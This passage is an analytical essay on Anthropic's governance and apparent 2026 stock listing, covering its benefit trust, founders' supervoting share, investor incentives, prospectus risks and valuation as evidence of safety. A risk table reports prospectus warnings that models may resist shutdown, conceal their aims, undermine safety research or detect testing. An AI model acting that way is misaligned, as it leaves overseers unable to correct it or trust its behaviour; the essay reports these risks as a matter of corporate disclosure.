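Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to run the nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee, where she can help limit the trust's power over the board.

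The seventh seat has already made a difference. Infobae reported that an appointment in April 2026 gave directors chosen by the trust their first majority. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an article on the forum LessWrong. The trust's directors had a majority for at most two months, then lacked one for at least four. While the seat was empty, the chief executive could break ties on the board.

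The trust's strength is hard to judge without knowing its exact terms. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported on 22 October that Anthropic had not disclosed them and that the trust could block important decisions. The charter in force before the listing suggests weaker powers. loops found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and inferred that the trust would then have to act through its directors. Anthropic may have published more of the agreement since then.

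The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" and said the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The blog AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not published the thresholds or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

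As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) summarised an academic paper that called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. It is unclear whether this power survived the listing. If it did, the founders' new vote would change who could use it. If ending the trust takes 75% of all votes and the Class F share counts, Class A shareholders could not end it alone, since they have only 49.9% between them, but the founders could do so with about half the Class A votes. The power would then protect investors from the trustees only when the founders agreed, and it would give the founders a way to remove the one body that can outvote them on the board.

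### If shareholders want a withheld model released

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would be very profitable but decides not to release it because the model hides its reasoning. Most public shareholders think the company is being too cautious.

Shareholders could put a proposal to a vote. If 90% of Class A votes supported it and the founders opposed it, it would get about 45% of all votes and fail. Even if it passed, it would probably be only advisory, because Delaware law leaves business decisions to the board.

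Shareholders could try to replace the directors, but the trust chooses most of them, and the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, decide who gets the other seats. A hostile buyer would have the same problem even after buying every Class A share. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or carry out an unwanted takeover, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

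Or they could sue, which would require only $2 million worth of shares. They would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or did something no sensible person would approve. A written test report describing the hidden reasoning would probably defeat all three claims. Anthropic also told investors before they bought that it might make decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

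So shareholders can't force the release while at least four founders oppose it. Their best chance is a split among the founders. If one founder abstained and the others split three to three, Founder LLC would generally vote in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. The proposal with 90% support would then pass, but the board could still ignore it.

If the founders change their minds, shareholders don't need to win a vote. Amodei runs the company and could release the model unless the board stopped him.

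### If the founders want to release a model the trustees fear

Now suppose that the founders want to release the model in a week and the trustees think it is dangerous.

Before the trustees can act, they have to know what the company is doing. The old charter required notice of some transfers of capable models, but an ordinary product launch may not count as one. The trustees' most likely source of information is the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust elected both to the board.

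The trustees can't forbid the release or dismiss Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that they can't dismiss him, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. But a majority of the board could do both. If the trust's three directors and the seventh director agreed, they could meet the same day, order the company to wait, and replace a chief executive who refused.

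If the seventh director sided with the founders, the vote would be four to three in favour of release. If the seat were empty and the old rule on ties still applied, Amodei would decide.

The trustees might also find that their own directors favour the release. They could remove those three and elect others, perhaps within days if they had candidates ready, but they could not replace the seventh director without the nominating committee. This is why Gadinis thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point. He said the trustees would have to "go through the effort of removing directors", and might not be able to remove a majority.

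Recruiting directors could take much longer than removing them. The trust left its fourth seat empty for more than four months in 2026, although the delay may have been due to the listing or the search for someone the founders would accept. New directors would also have to study the evidence and reach their own conclusions, since they owe duties to the company and its shareholders and can't simply follow the trustees' orders.

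The process could therefore take a day if four directors already shared the trustees' concern, and months if they didn't, in which case a week's notice would probably be too short. The trustees could still do some good after the release, because Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls and can withdraw a model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But withdrawing a model is little help if someone has already used it to cause serious harm, and does nothing about a model that is already dangerous inside the company.

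Even four determined directors might not succeed. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but staff and investors got him reinstated within days. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients and investors at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a former OpenAI adviser who had talked to Anthropic about the trust's design, thought it could. If Israel is right, it is partly because the trustees have less power than OpenAI's directors had. That reassures investors but makes the trust a weaker safeguard.

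### The case for and against the founders' vote

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have stayed together since leaving OpenAI over safety. Without the Class F share, investors who bought Anthropic purely for its growth could have filled three seats on the board and won every general vote. The founders receive no extra money from the share. Infobae points out that dividing this kind of control among seven people is unusual, and that Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta alone. A founder who became reckless or greedy would need to persuade three others.

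These are good arguments for protecting Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but much weaker ones for trusting the founders, because no known rule requires Founder LLC to vote for safety. The founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, as Anthropic admits in the prospectus, and they may also differ from the public's. Each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Even after giving away 80% of it, each would have about $4 billion left, and would lose $400 million if the shares fell by 10%.

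Supervoting shares let the founders keep majority control without owning a majority of the company, which can look like a power grab. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that such shares are now common in technology companies and are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure. The trust already had the right to elect most of the directors, so the founders didn't need these shares to keep investors from taking over the board.

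Founder control can also block shareholders who want more caution. Reuters, comparing Anthropic with Meta, recalled that activist investors had tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that Meta resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Like those investors, a pension fund worried about Claude could ask questions and make proposals, but it could not win a vote unless the founders agreed with it or were divided.

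Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued in a 2020 paper with Lucian Bebchuk that directors who are allowed to consider the interests of groups other than shareholders usually have little incentive to do so. In November 2026, he and Frazier discussed Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), including what would make a commitment to safety last when it was in "stark tension with profit".

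The trust is Anthropic's best answer to this objection, because the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. The founders would be easier to trust if the trust could fill its fourth seat without their consent. This change would not give shareholders control, so the founders can't reject it by arguing that investors might corrupt the mission. They could reasonably worry that five trustees who choose their own successors might make serious mistakes too. A narrower change would let the trust's directors delay a release for, say, 60 days, which would give the trustees time to replace directors but not let them run the company.

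### Pressure without votes

Anthropic's investors have little say in its decisions, but they can still influence it by selling their shares, which lowers the value of the shares employees own. Suppose an employee owns 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the listing price. If Anthropic withholds a model and the shares fall by 30%, the employee loses about $250,000. Some employees would probably accept this, since many joined because of the mission. Others might leave for a competitor, and Anthropic would have to give new recruits more shares to offer the same pay, which the founders would notice long before an annual meeting.

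A lower share price also means selling more shares to raise the same sum. At most companies, founders risk losing control this way. Anthropic's founders don't, because the Class F share always has 50.1% of the vote, so they should find it easier to tolerate a fall in the price. Anthropic also has little need to raise money soon, since its listing left it with enough cash to easily survive a year without growth.

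Lenders and suppliers can apply more pressure because Anthropic is contractually obliged to pay them, even if the trustees, the founders and every shareholder agree that it should slow down. Some of its borrowing gets more expensive if it misses revenue targets. Its largest suppliers hold mostly non-voting shares, but they can refuse to sell it extra computing capacity or to renegotiate its payments. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a court would put its creditors ahead of all five classes of shareholders and give the mission no special priority.

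Shareholders can also sue if they think Anthropic misled them. They don't need to own $2 million worth of shares or argue about the balance between profit and safety. Suppose Anthropic announces that a model will be ready in March when it has already decided to hold the model back. When the truth comes out, the shares fall by $10. Investors who bought 100 million shares between the announcement and the fall could claim about $1 billion. They would have a much weaker case if Anthropic had withheld the model without saying anything misleading.

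Lawsuits of this kind could help the mission as well as hurt it. If Anthropic told investors that a model had passed its safety tests when it hadn't, shareholders could sue over that too. Gadinis thinks regulators' and investors' demand for openness may be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. But fear of lawsuits may make the company promise less. Courts often dismiss claims based on broad assurances, such as Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary", because the assurances are too vague to be false. A promise to pause training when a model fails a named test would be much easier to enforce, so Anthropic's lawyers have a reason to advise against making one.

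## How do investors view a safety-focused AI company?

Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no power over the company, yet in November 2026 investors ordered about six times as many shares as it was selling. Hardly any of the fund managers and analysts who explained this demand to reporters mentioned safety. By contrast, some of Anthropic's first backers also gave large sums to prevent AI disasters.

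### From worried donors to index funds

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, had already spent years paying for research into how AI might destroy humanity. He invested in AI companies partly so that the founders would hear his concerns, and partly to take the place of investors who had none. In an April 2023 interview, he said he thought this strategy had failed. He was glad a safety-focused lab existed, but he also saw it as a form of proliferation. A month earlier, he had signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

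Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety groups, invested in the same round. He reportedly later moved his shares into a nonprofit to avoid a conflict between his grants and his own wealth.

Investors who care about safety may accept lower profits if the company makes AI safer, but whoever buys their shares may not. In April 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates supplied $500 million of the $580 million in Anthropic's second funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had also promised large donations to reduce the risks of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had seen warning signs and had therefore given FTX non-voting shares and kept it off the board. FTX collapsed that November, and prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of investing its customers' money. Its stake in Anthropic later passed to other investors.

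FTX's administrators sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and others included the trading firm Jane Street. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, but a Gulf fund's company still bought part of the stake a year before Amodei told staff he would seek Gulf investment. The stake had been about 8% of Anthropic. If later rounds had diluted it to 2%, it would have been worth about $30 billion at the listing price.

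Anthropic offered venture and growth funds a chance to back the company that would lead AI development. In an investor presentation that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That is a reason to invest early in any leading developer, whether or not it focuses on safety.

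Lead investors have praised Anthropic's safety work, usually as one strength among several. In the company's funding announcements, Divesh Makan of ICONIQ mentioned its values and responsible AI along with its research and attention to customers. Choo Yong Cheen of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, listed safety along with performance and scale. Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, and both firms had just bought shares and wanted others to value them highly.

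These investors' holdings are better evidence of their motives than their statements about any one company. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round, has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Sequoia has backed OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. An investor that invests in several competing laboratories is mostly betting on AI as a whole.

Index funds don't judge the company, because they buy every company in an index in proportion to its size. The research firm Intropic expected them to buy about 28% of the shares on offer, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

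### Do customers and staff reward safety?

Anthropic told investors that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Amodei had similarly argued in December 2025 that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

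*The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a 2024 report by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, gives some support to the idea that safety attracts customers. Menlo surveyed 600 technology managers at American companies, and as reasons for switching models, 46% gave security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. But Menlo is a large Anthropic shareholder, and the question combined two concerns. A bank afraid of leaking account numbers would give the same answer as one afraid of helping someone build a biological weapon, and the first fear is probably much more common.

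Investors sometimes present such surveys as neutral. Inter Capital, an investment firm promoting Anthropic, cites "independent" data that put Claude's share of companies' coding work at 42% to 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI. The figures match two later surveys by Menlo. Inter Capital also lists Anthropic's legal form, its trust and its safety research as selling points in regulated industries, but it puts coding first. That order is probably right, since coding tools have been Anthropic's fastest-growing products and customers can measure how well they work.

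At least one large customer has cited responsible AI as a reason for choosing Claude. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to make Claude available to 470,000 employees, and its technology head, Ranjit Bawa, said the two companies had similar approaches to responsible AI. Deloitte also earns money helping its clients use Claude, so it had a financial reason to praise the product.

The evidence that a safety reputation helps a company hire and keep staff is a little better. The venture firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. About 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. But DeepMind kept 78% without a comparable safety reputation, and Anthropic's shares were rising fast enough to keep people who had no interest in the mission.

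Being ready for regulation has helped less. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on safety frameworks, but OpenAI and Google already had frameworks too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors.

Withholding a model for safety reasons can also advertise it to investors, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is highly capable. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fortune (2026) called the stance unusual for a company preparing to list but said it could pay off in the long run. Fortune compared the decision with OpenAI's in 2019 to withhold GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

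### What safety could cost shareholders

The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case of Anthropic losing a contract over safety, and the contract was small. Newsbeast, a Greek news site citing Politico, reported that Anthropic told investors its public positions on safety and regulation could also lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable visa decisions for its staff and worse treatment in government purchasing. The US Commerce Department had also restricted exports of two Anthropic models until late June 2026, although it is hard to tell how much of this was due to politics and how much to the models' capabilities.

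Some safety measures annoy customers. Mowshowitz mentions problems with data retention for Fable among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. If Anthropic keeps customers' data to catch misuse, a bank or law firm with strict confidentiality rules may choose another supplier.

Investors might also pay less for shares that give them so little say in the company. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0. It said the score could rise to 8.5 or fall to 5.5 depending on what the prospectus revealed, including whether the founders would have control.

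The listing suggests that the votes were worth very little. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N shares, which have almost no voting rights, at the same $83 that the public paid for voting shares. As suppliers to Anthropic, they had other reasons to invest, and the shares regain their votes when sold. But if outside investors' votes had been valuable, the companies could have asked for a discount. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders anyway, so a buyer loses almost nothing by giving up a vote.

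None of this shows what investors would have paid if Class A shares had carried real control. Some may have offered less because of the founders' vote, but demand was several times the supply. The main financial cost of safety would come from long delays to new models, and Anthropic's longest disclosed delay is a little over a month.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic's October prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's prospectus devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. Many of Anthropic's risks are common to technology companies, such as hackers, a shortage of chips from Taiwan, or the loss of a large customer.

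The table lists the main safety-related risks. It draws on accounts by Nolan, Hindustan Times and Boston 25 News, and on NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning about moral status comes from *Anthropic IPO Warns Its AI Could Blackmail People*. The last column is partly inference.

| Risk | What Anthropic warns of | What shareholders could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models acting on their own | Models may resist shutdown, conceal their aims or undermine Anthropic's own research | Money for damages, lawsuits and repairs |
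| Misuse | Users may get past safeguards to make weapons or attack computer systems | Reputation, sales and damages |
| Unreliable tests | Models may notice that someone is testing them, and staff may misjudge which models are safe to release | Sales of any model Anthropic has to withdraw |
| Accidents elsewhere | Another developer's accident could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation | Sales and freedom to release models, even if Anthropic was careful |
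| Spending on safety | Safety work needs money and compute, and the returns are unclear | Profits, and possibly Anthropic's place at the frontier |
| Moral status of models | Anthropic may limit its own operations, beyond what the law requires, if models might be sentient | Sales of some uses of Claude |

Only the last two rows describe how caution could lose shareholders money. In the other rows, shareholders lose money because Anthropic or someone else wasn't careful enough, so spending on safety could protect them. The risk of accidents elsewhere also gives shareholders a financial reason to want rivals to be careful.

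Insurance may not cover a large accident. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise.

Lawyers have good reasons to make the list of risks in a prospectus long. US rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares risky. If the prospectus says something false or omits something important, buyers can sue, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Suppose Anthropic had concealed a break-in by one of its models, and the share price fell from $83 to $50 when the news came out. People who had bought in the offering could claim $33 a share unless Anthropic showed that something else had caused the fall. Claims on all 980 million shares would total about $32 billion.

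Courts often dismiss lawsuits over a company's optimistic statements if the company printed a specific, relevant warning beside them. An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing compared with a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

A company can also mislead investors by describing something as possible when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Facebook, which had warned that others might misuse its users' data when it knew someone already had. The ruling gives Anthropic's lawyers a reason to disclose real incidents along with hypothetical ones.

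The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic, and even helped sell the product, whereas the company can be liable for what it writes in a prospectus. That is true, but the liability is mostly for leaving risks out. Nobody is likely to sue Anthropic because its AI turned out to be less dangerous than it warned. The warnings therefore show that management considered a catastrophe plausible enough to disclose, but not how likely it thinks one is. Nolan reports that Amodei has elsewhere put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

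### Why the share price barely reflects extinction

Shareholders who see a 10% to 25% chance that AI will kill everyone can't reduce that risk by switching to another investment. Mowshowitz writes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds "perform identically".

Suppose a share in either of two AI companies will be worth $100 in ten years. One company then cuts its safety tests, which raises the future value of its shares to $110 but creates a 5% chance that its AI kills everyone. That disaster would kill the shareholders of both companies, and in the other 95% of cases a share in the reckless company is worth $10 more. An investor who considers only money they will be alive to spend should therefore pay more for the reckless company.

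Most people also want to stay alive, but an investor who refuses to put $2,000 into the reckless company barely changes the risk and gives up the higher return. A very large group of investors would have to refuse together to make the company safer, and each of them would be tempted to invest anyway.

Share prices can reflect the risk of disasters small enough for investors to survive. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for "whether or not they can scale". An accident that made customers leave or led Congress to ban a product would reduce profits, so shareholders have a reason to prevent it.

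Even then, shareholders don't bear the whole cost. If a company worth $1.5 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, they can lose $1.5 trillion at most. Insurers might cover a little of the remainder, and the victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

Investors' reaction to Amodei's September 2026 essay also suggests that the risk of extinction has little effect on share prices. Technology shares recovered partly because he and Altman said their companies would not cut investment, an assurance that did not reduce that risk.

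### Interest rates and the end of the world

Interest rates might be a better guide than share prices to what investors expect from AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, first published in 2023, argues that rates should rise if people expect either extinction or extremely fast growth.

Suppose someone asks to borrow $100 for ten years, and you think there is a 20% chance that nobody will be alive to repay you. To get $100 back on average, you need a promise of $125, which is an extra 2.3% a year. Expecting fast growth also raises interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would like to borrow.

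A standard formula combines the two effects:

*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is people's impatience, *x* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, and people expect 1.5% growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 2.5%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 7.5%. If people instead expected 20% growth and no risk of extinction, it would be 21%.

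Real rates on 30-year US government bonds were only about 1.5% when Chow and his co-authors wrote, so they concluded that markets expected neither kind of transformation within about 30 years. They also showed that long-term real rates have tended to be higher in countries with higher growth forecasts. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth raises future profits but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today. The profits might also go to companies that don't exist yet.

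One objection is that investors who expect a disaster can't easily profit from being right. A bet on rising interest rates pays off only if other people come to share their fear while there is still time to spend the money. Chow and his co-authors reply that a pessimist can also borrow and spend now. That is true, but most people can borrow only a few times their income, and it would take an enormous number of such borrowers to move the world's bond markets.

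The method is also poor at detecting moderate fears. If investors shared Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate of the risk and spread it evenly over 20 years, interest rates would rise by only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. Long-term real rates in the United States rose by roughly one point between early 2023 and mid-2025, but heavy government borrowing could easily explain that. People who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, which pushes rates down.

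*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) looks for a more direct effect by measuring bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this would mean that investors expected less growth, or thought an extreme outcome less likely, after seeing a better AI system. They may have found the new systems disappointing, or the simple model may leave out something important, such as saving by people who fear for their jobs.

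Low interest rates in 2023 are decent evidence that most investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon, but they aren't evidence of whether those investors were right. The rates also can't show whether investors consider Anthropic more careful than OpenAI, because a higher risk of extinction affects everyone's bonds, whichever company causes it.

### The listing

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November 2026 it raised the number to 980 million and set the price at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion. Of this, $79.4 billion went to the company, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Each founder sold about $280 million of shares, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The banks later used an option to buy extra shares, which brought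 the total to $93.5 billion, Reuters reported.

Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* mentions unconfirmed reports of almost $500 billion in orders. That fits with orders of six times the supply, but it overstates how much investors wanted to spend, because a fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to get a sixth of its order has a reason to ask for $600 million. Investors had also become less enthusiastic since early October, when reports suggested a valuation of around $2 trillion, compared with a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share.

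| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| Highest | $115.10 | +39% |
| Lowest | $92.72 | +12% |
| Close | $97.17 | +17% |

Investors who got shares in Anthropic's offering had made 17% by the end of the first day, while those who bought at the opening had lost 13%, based on prices in Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Anthropic would have raised another $13.6 billion if it had sold its own shares at the closing price. The discount was fairly normal, as American listings since 1980 have risen by about 19% on average on their first day, by Ritter's figures. Anthropic's shares fell again the next day, along with those of other AI companies.

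Buyers seem to have wanted a leading AI company. Kat Liu of the research firm IPOX said investors would still pay a premium for companies that could become long-term leaders in AI, according to Head Topics. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* quoted Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management as saying investors "still want the exposure". Anthropic had also just reported that its run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October.

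In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes said that a price of about $2 trillion for Anthropic would require lasting revenue, higher margins, loyal customers and cash left over after paying for the next generation of compute. None of these conditions is about safety, although a serious accident could affect all of them. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that PitchBook valued the shares at $79, slightly less than the offer price.

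Individual investors were less excited about Anthropic's IPO than the headlines suggested. They traded about $772 million of the shares on the first day, the most for any listing since at least 2012, but this was less than 1% of that day's trading in the stock. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, reports that only 0.2% of the fund company Vanguard's self-directed customers bought any. The typical buyer among them spent about $1,950. Anthropic also reportedly reserved about 20% of the shares in the offering for individuals.

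Some people who share the founders' fears opposed Anthropic's listing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on self-improving AI. An open letter that week condemned the company's "reckless attempt to amass power", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

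Many existing shareholders can't sell yet. The National reports that their shares will become available in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports, and that PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast. Employees who joined for the mission and any early backers who still hold shares will then be able to sell. Most buyers will probably be funds that also own shares in Anthropic's competitors.

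## Is a rising valuation evidence of responsible conduct?

If businesses choose Claude because Anthropic is cautious, investors who buy the company's shares for growth may be rewarding that caution without meaning to. In that case, the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.6 trillion in December 2026 would be some evidence that it has behaved responsibly.

### The claim that safety sells

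Dario Amodei made most of this argument in December 2025, when Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion. Semafor paraphrased him as telling Fortune that the company's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI. His own words, quoted in Kahn (2025), *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, were milder. He spoke of "synergies" between safety research and products for businesses, and said businesses "value trust and reliability".

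The strongest form of the argument starts with a responsible company studying how its models fail, which makes them better than competitors' models at following instructions and protecting confidential information. Businesses buy more as a result, and investors who see the sales pay more for the shares. An outsider who sees the valuation rise can therefore conclude that the company has probably been responsible. Amodei did not draw that last conclusion, which needs the most support because it holds only if careless companies do noticeably worse.

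The claim that safety and profit can coexist is much easier to defend, since Anthropic has paid for safety research and become one of the most valuable companies in the world. But careless companies might do just as well, so a rising valuation is poor evidence of responsible conduct. A full restaurant is poor evidence of a clean kitchen for a similar reason, because diners taste the food but never see the kitchen.

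Two months later, Amodei sounded closer to the weaker claim. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers an interview in which he described the company's struggle to balance its mission with commercial pressure. He called the pressure to survive economically while keeping its values "just incredible", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic was supposed to be a safe alternative to OpenAI*.

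Kahn's article has evidence for both sides. A Salesforce manager said that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn writes that Claude wins business customers largely because it is better at their tasks. The design company Figma chose it for its code, and Microsoft chose it for its handling of spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time for compiling a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes.

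Reliability is only part of safety, though. Customers have a strong incentive to test whether Claude follows their instructions, but very little to check whether it would help a stranger attack a power grid.

### What a valuation measures

A valuation is investors' estimate of what a company's future payments to shareholders are worth today. If those payments grow at a steady rate forever, the estimate is

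*V* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

where *C* is next year's payment, *r* is the yearly return investors demand, and *g* is the growth rate. Suppose investors expect $60 billion next year and 5% growth, and demand a 9% return. The company is worth $60 billion divided by 0.04, or $1.5 trillion. If interest rates rise and investors demand 10%, the same company is worth $1.2 trillion. It has lost a fifth of its value without doing anything differently.

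The company's conduct matters in this formula only if it changes the payments or the return investors demand. Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion and would prevent attacks on hospitals that do $3 billion of damage. If the company would bear only $400 million of that damage, through lawsuits and lost sales, skipping the measure raises the company's value by $600 million and leaves the world as a whole $2 billion worse off. If courts made the company pay for all the damage, skipping the measure would lower its value by $2 billion, and its valuation would reflect this part of its conduct quite well.

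Extinction is the extreme case of a harm that a valuation doesn't reflect, because nobody would be left to lose money on the shares. Investors also can't reward safety work they can't see, and much of it happens in internal tests that developers don't publish.

### How far a rise should move a belief

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company is responsible. You then learn that its valuation has risen a lot. You estimate that this happens to 60% of responsible companies and 50% of irresponsible ones. Out of 200 companies, half of them responsible, 60 responsible and 50 irresponsible ones would see a large rise. So 60 of the 110 companies with large rises are responsible, which is about 55%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the same answer:

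(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 55%

The news has moved your estimate by only five percentage points because the two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.5, are so close. The table shows how different facts about the market could change these probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

| What you know about the market | Chance of a large rise if responsible | Chance if irresponsible | New estimate that the company is responsible |
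| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Customers can check safety and leave careless suppliers | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Careless companies also pay for the harm they cause | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Customers mostly want the newest model, and safety work delays it | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| The company already sells the best coding model | 90% | 88% | 51% |

The last row is probably closest to Anthropic's situation. Once you know that Claude is very good at writing code and that revenue has multiplied, you would expect a large rise in valuation whether or not the company is careful, so the rise adds almost no evidence about whether it is.

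Anthropic's valuation rose in three rounds in a row after March 2025, mostly because sales were growing. If the first rise was due to good code, the others probably were too. Applying the original numbers three times would bring the estimate to 63%, but this would wrongly treat each round as new evidence.

Good evidence for the second row would come from comparing two equally capable models with different safety records. If customers paid more for the safer one, or left a developer after an accident that hadn't affected them, careless companies would be less likely to reach such high valuations.

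### Valuations and safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to grade developers. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts grade the companies on evidence that includes the companies' own survey answers, and the index averages their grades on the US grade-point scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

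The grades in the table are from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, except OpenAI's letter grade, which is from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's market value on 3 December is from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and its fully diluted value is calculated from the same share price. The SpaceX figure is from the Los Angeles Times.

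| Company | Latest valuation | Safety grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.63 trillion, or about $2.2 trillion fully diluted (December 2026) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | $852 billion (March 2026); reportedly sought about $1.4 trillion in September | C (2.28) |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | about $1.75 trillion (June 2026) | F (0.65), for xAI only |

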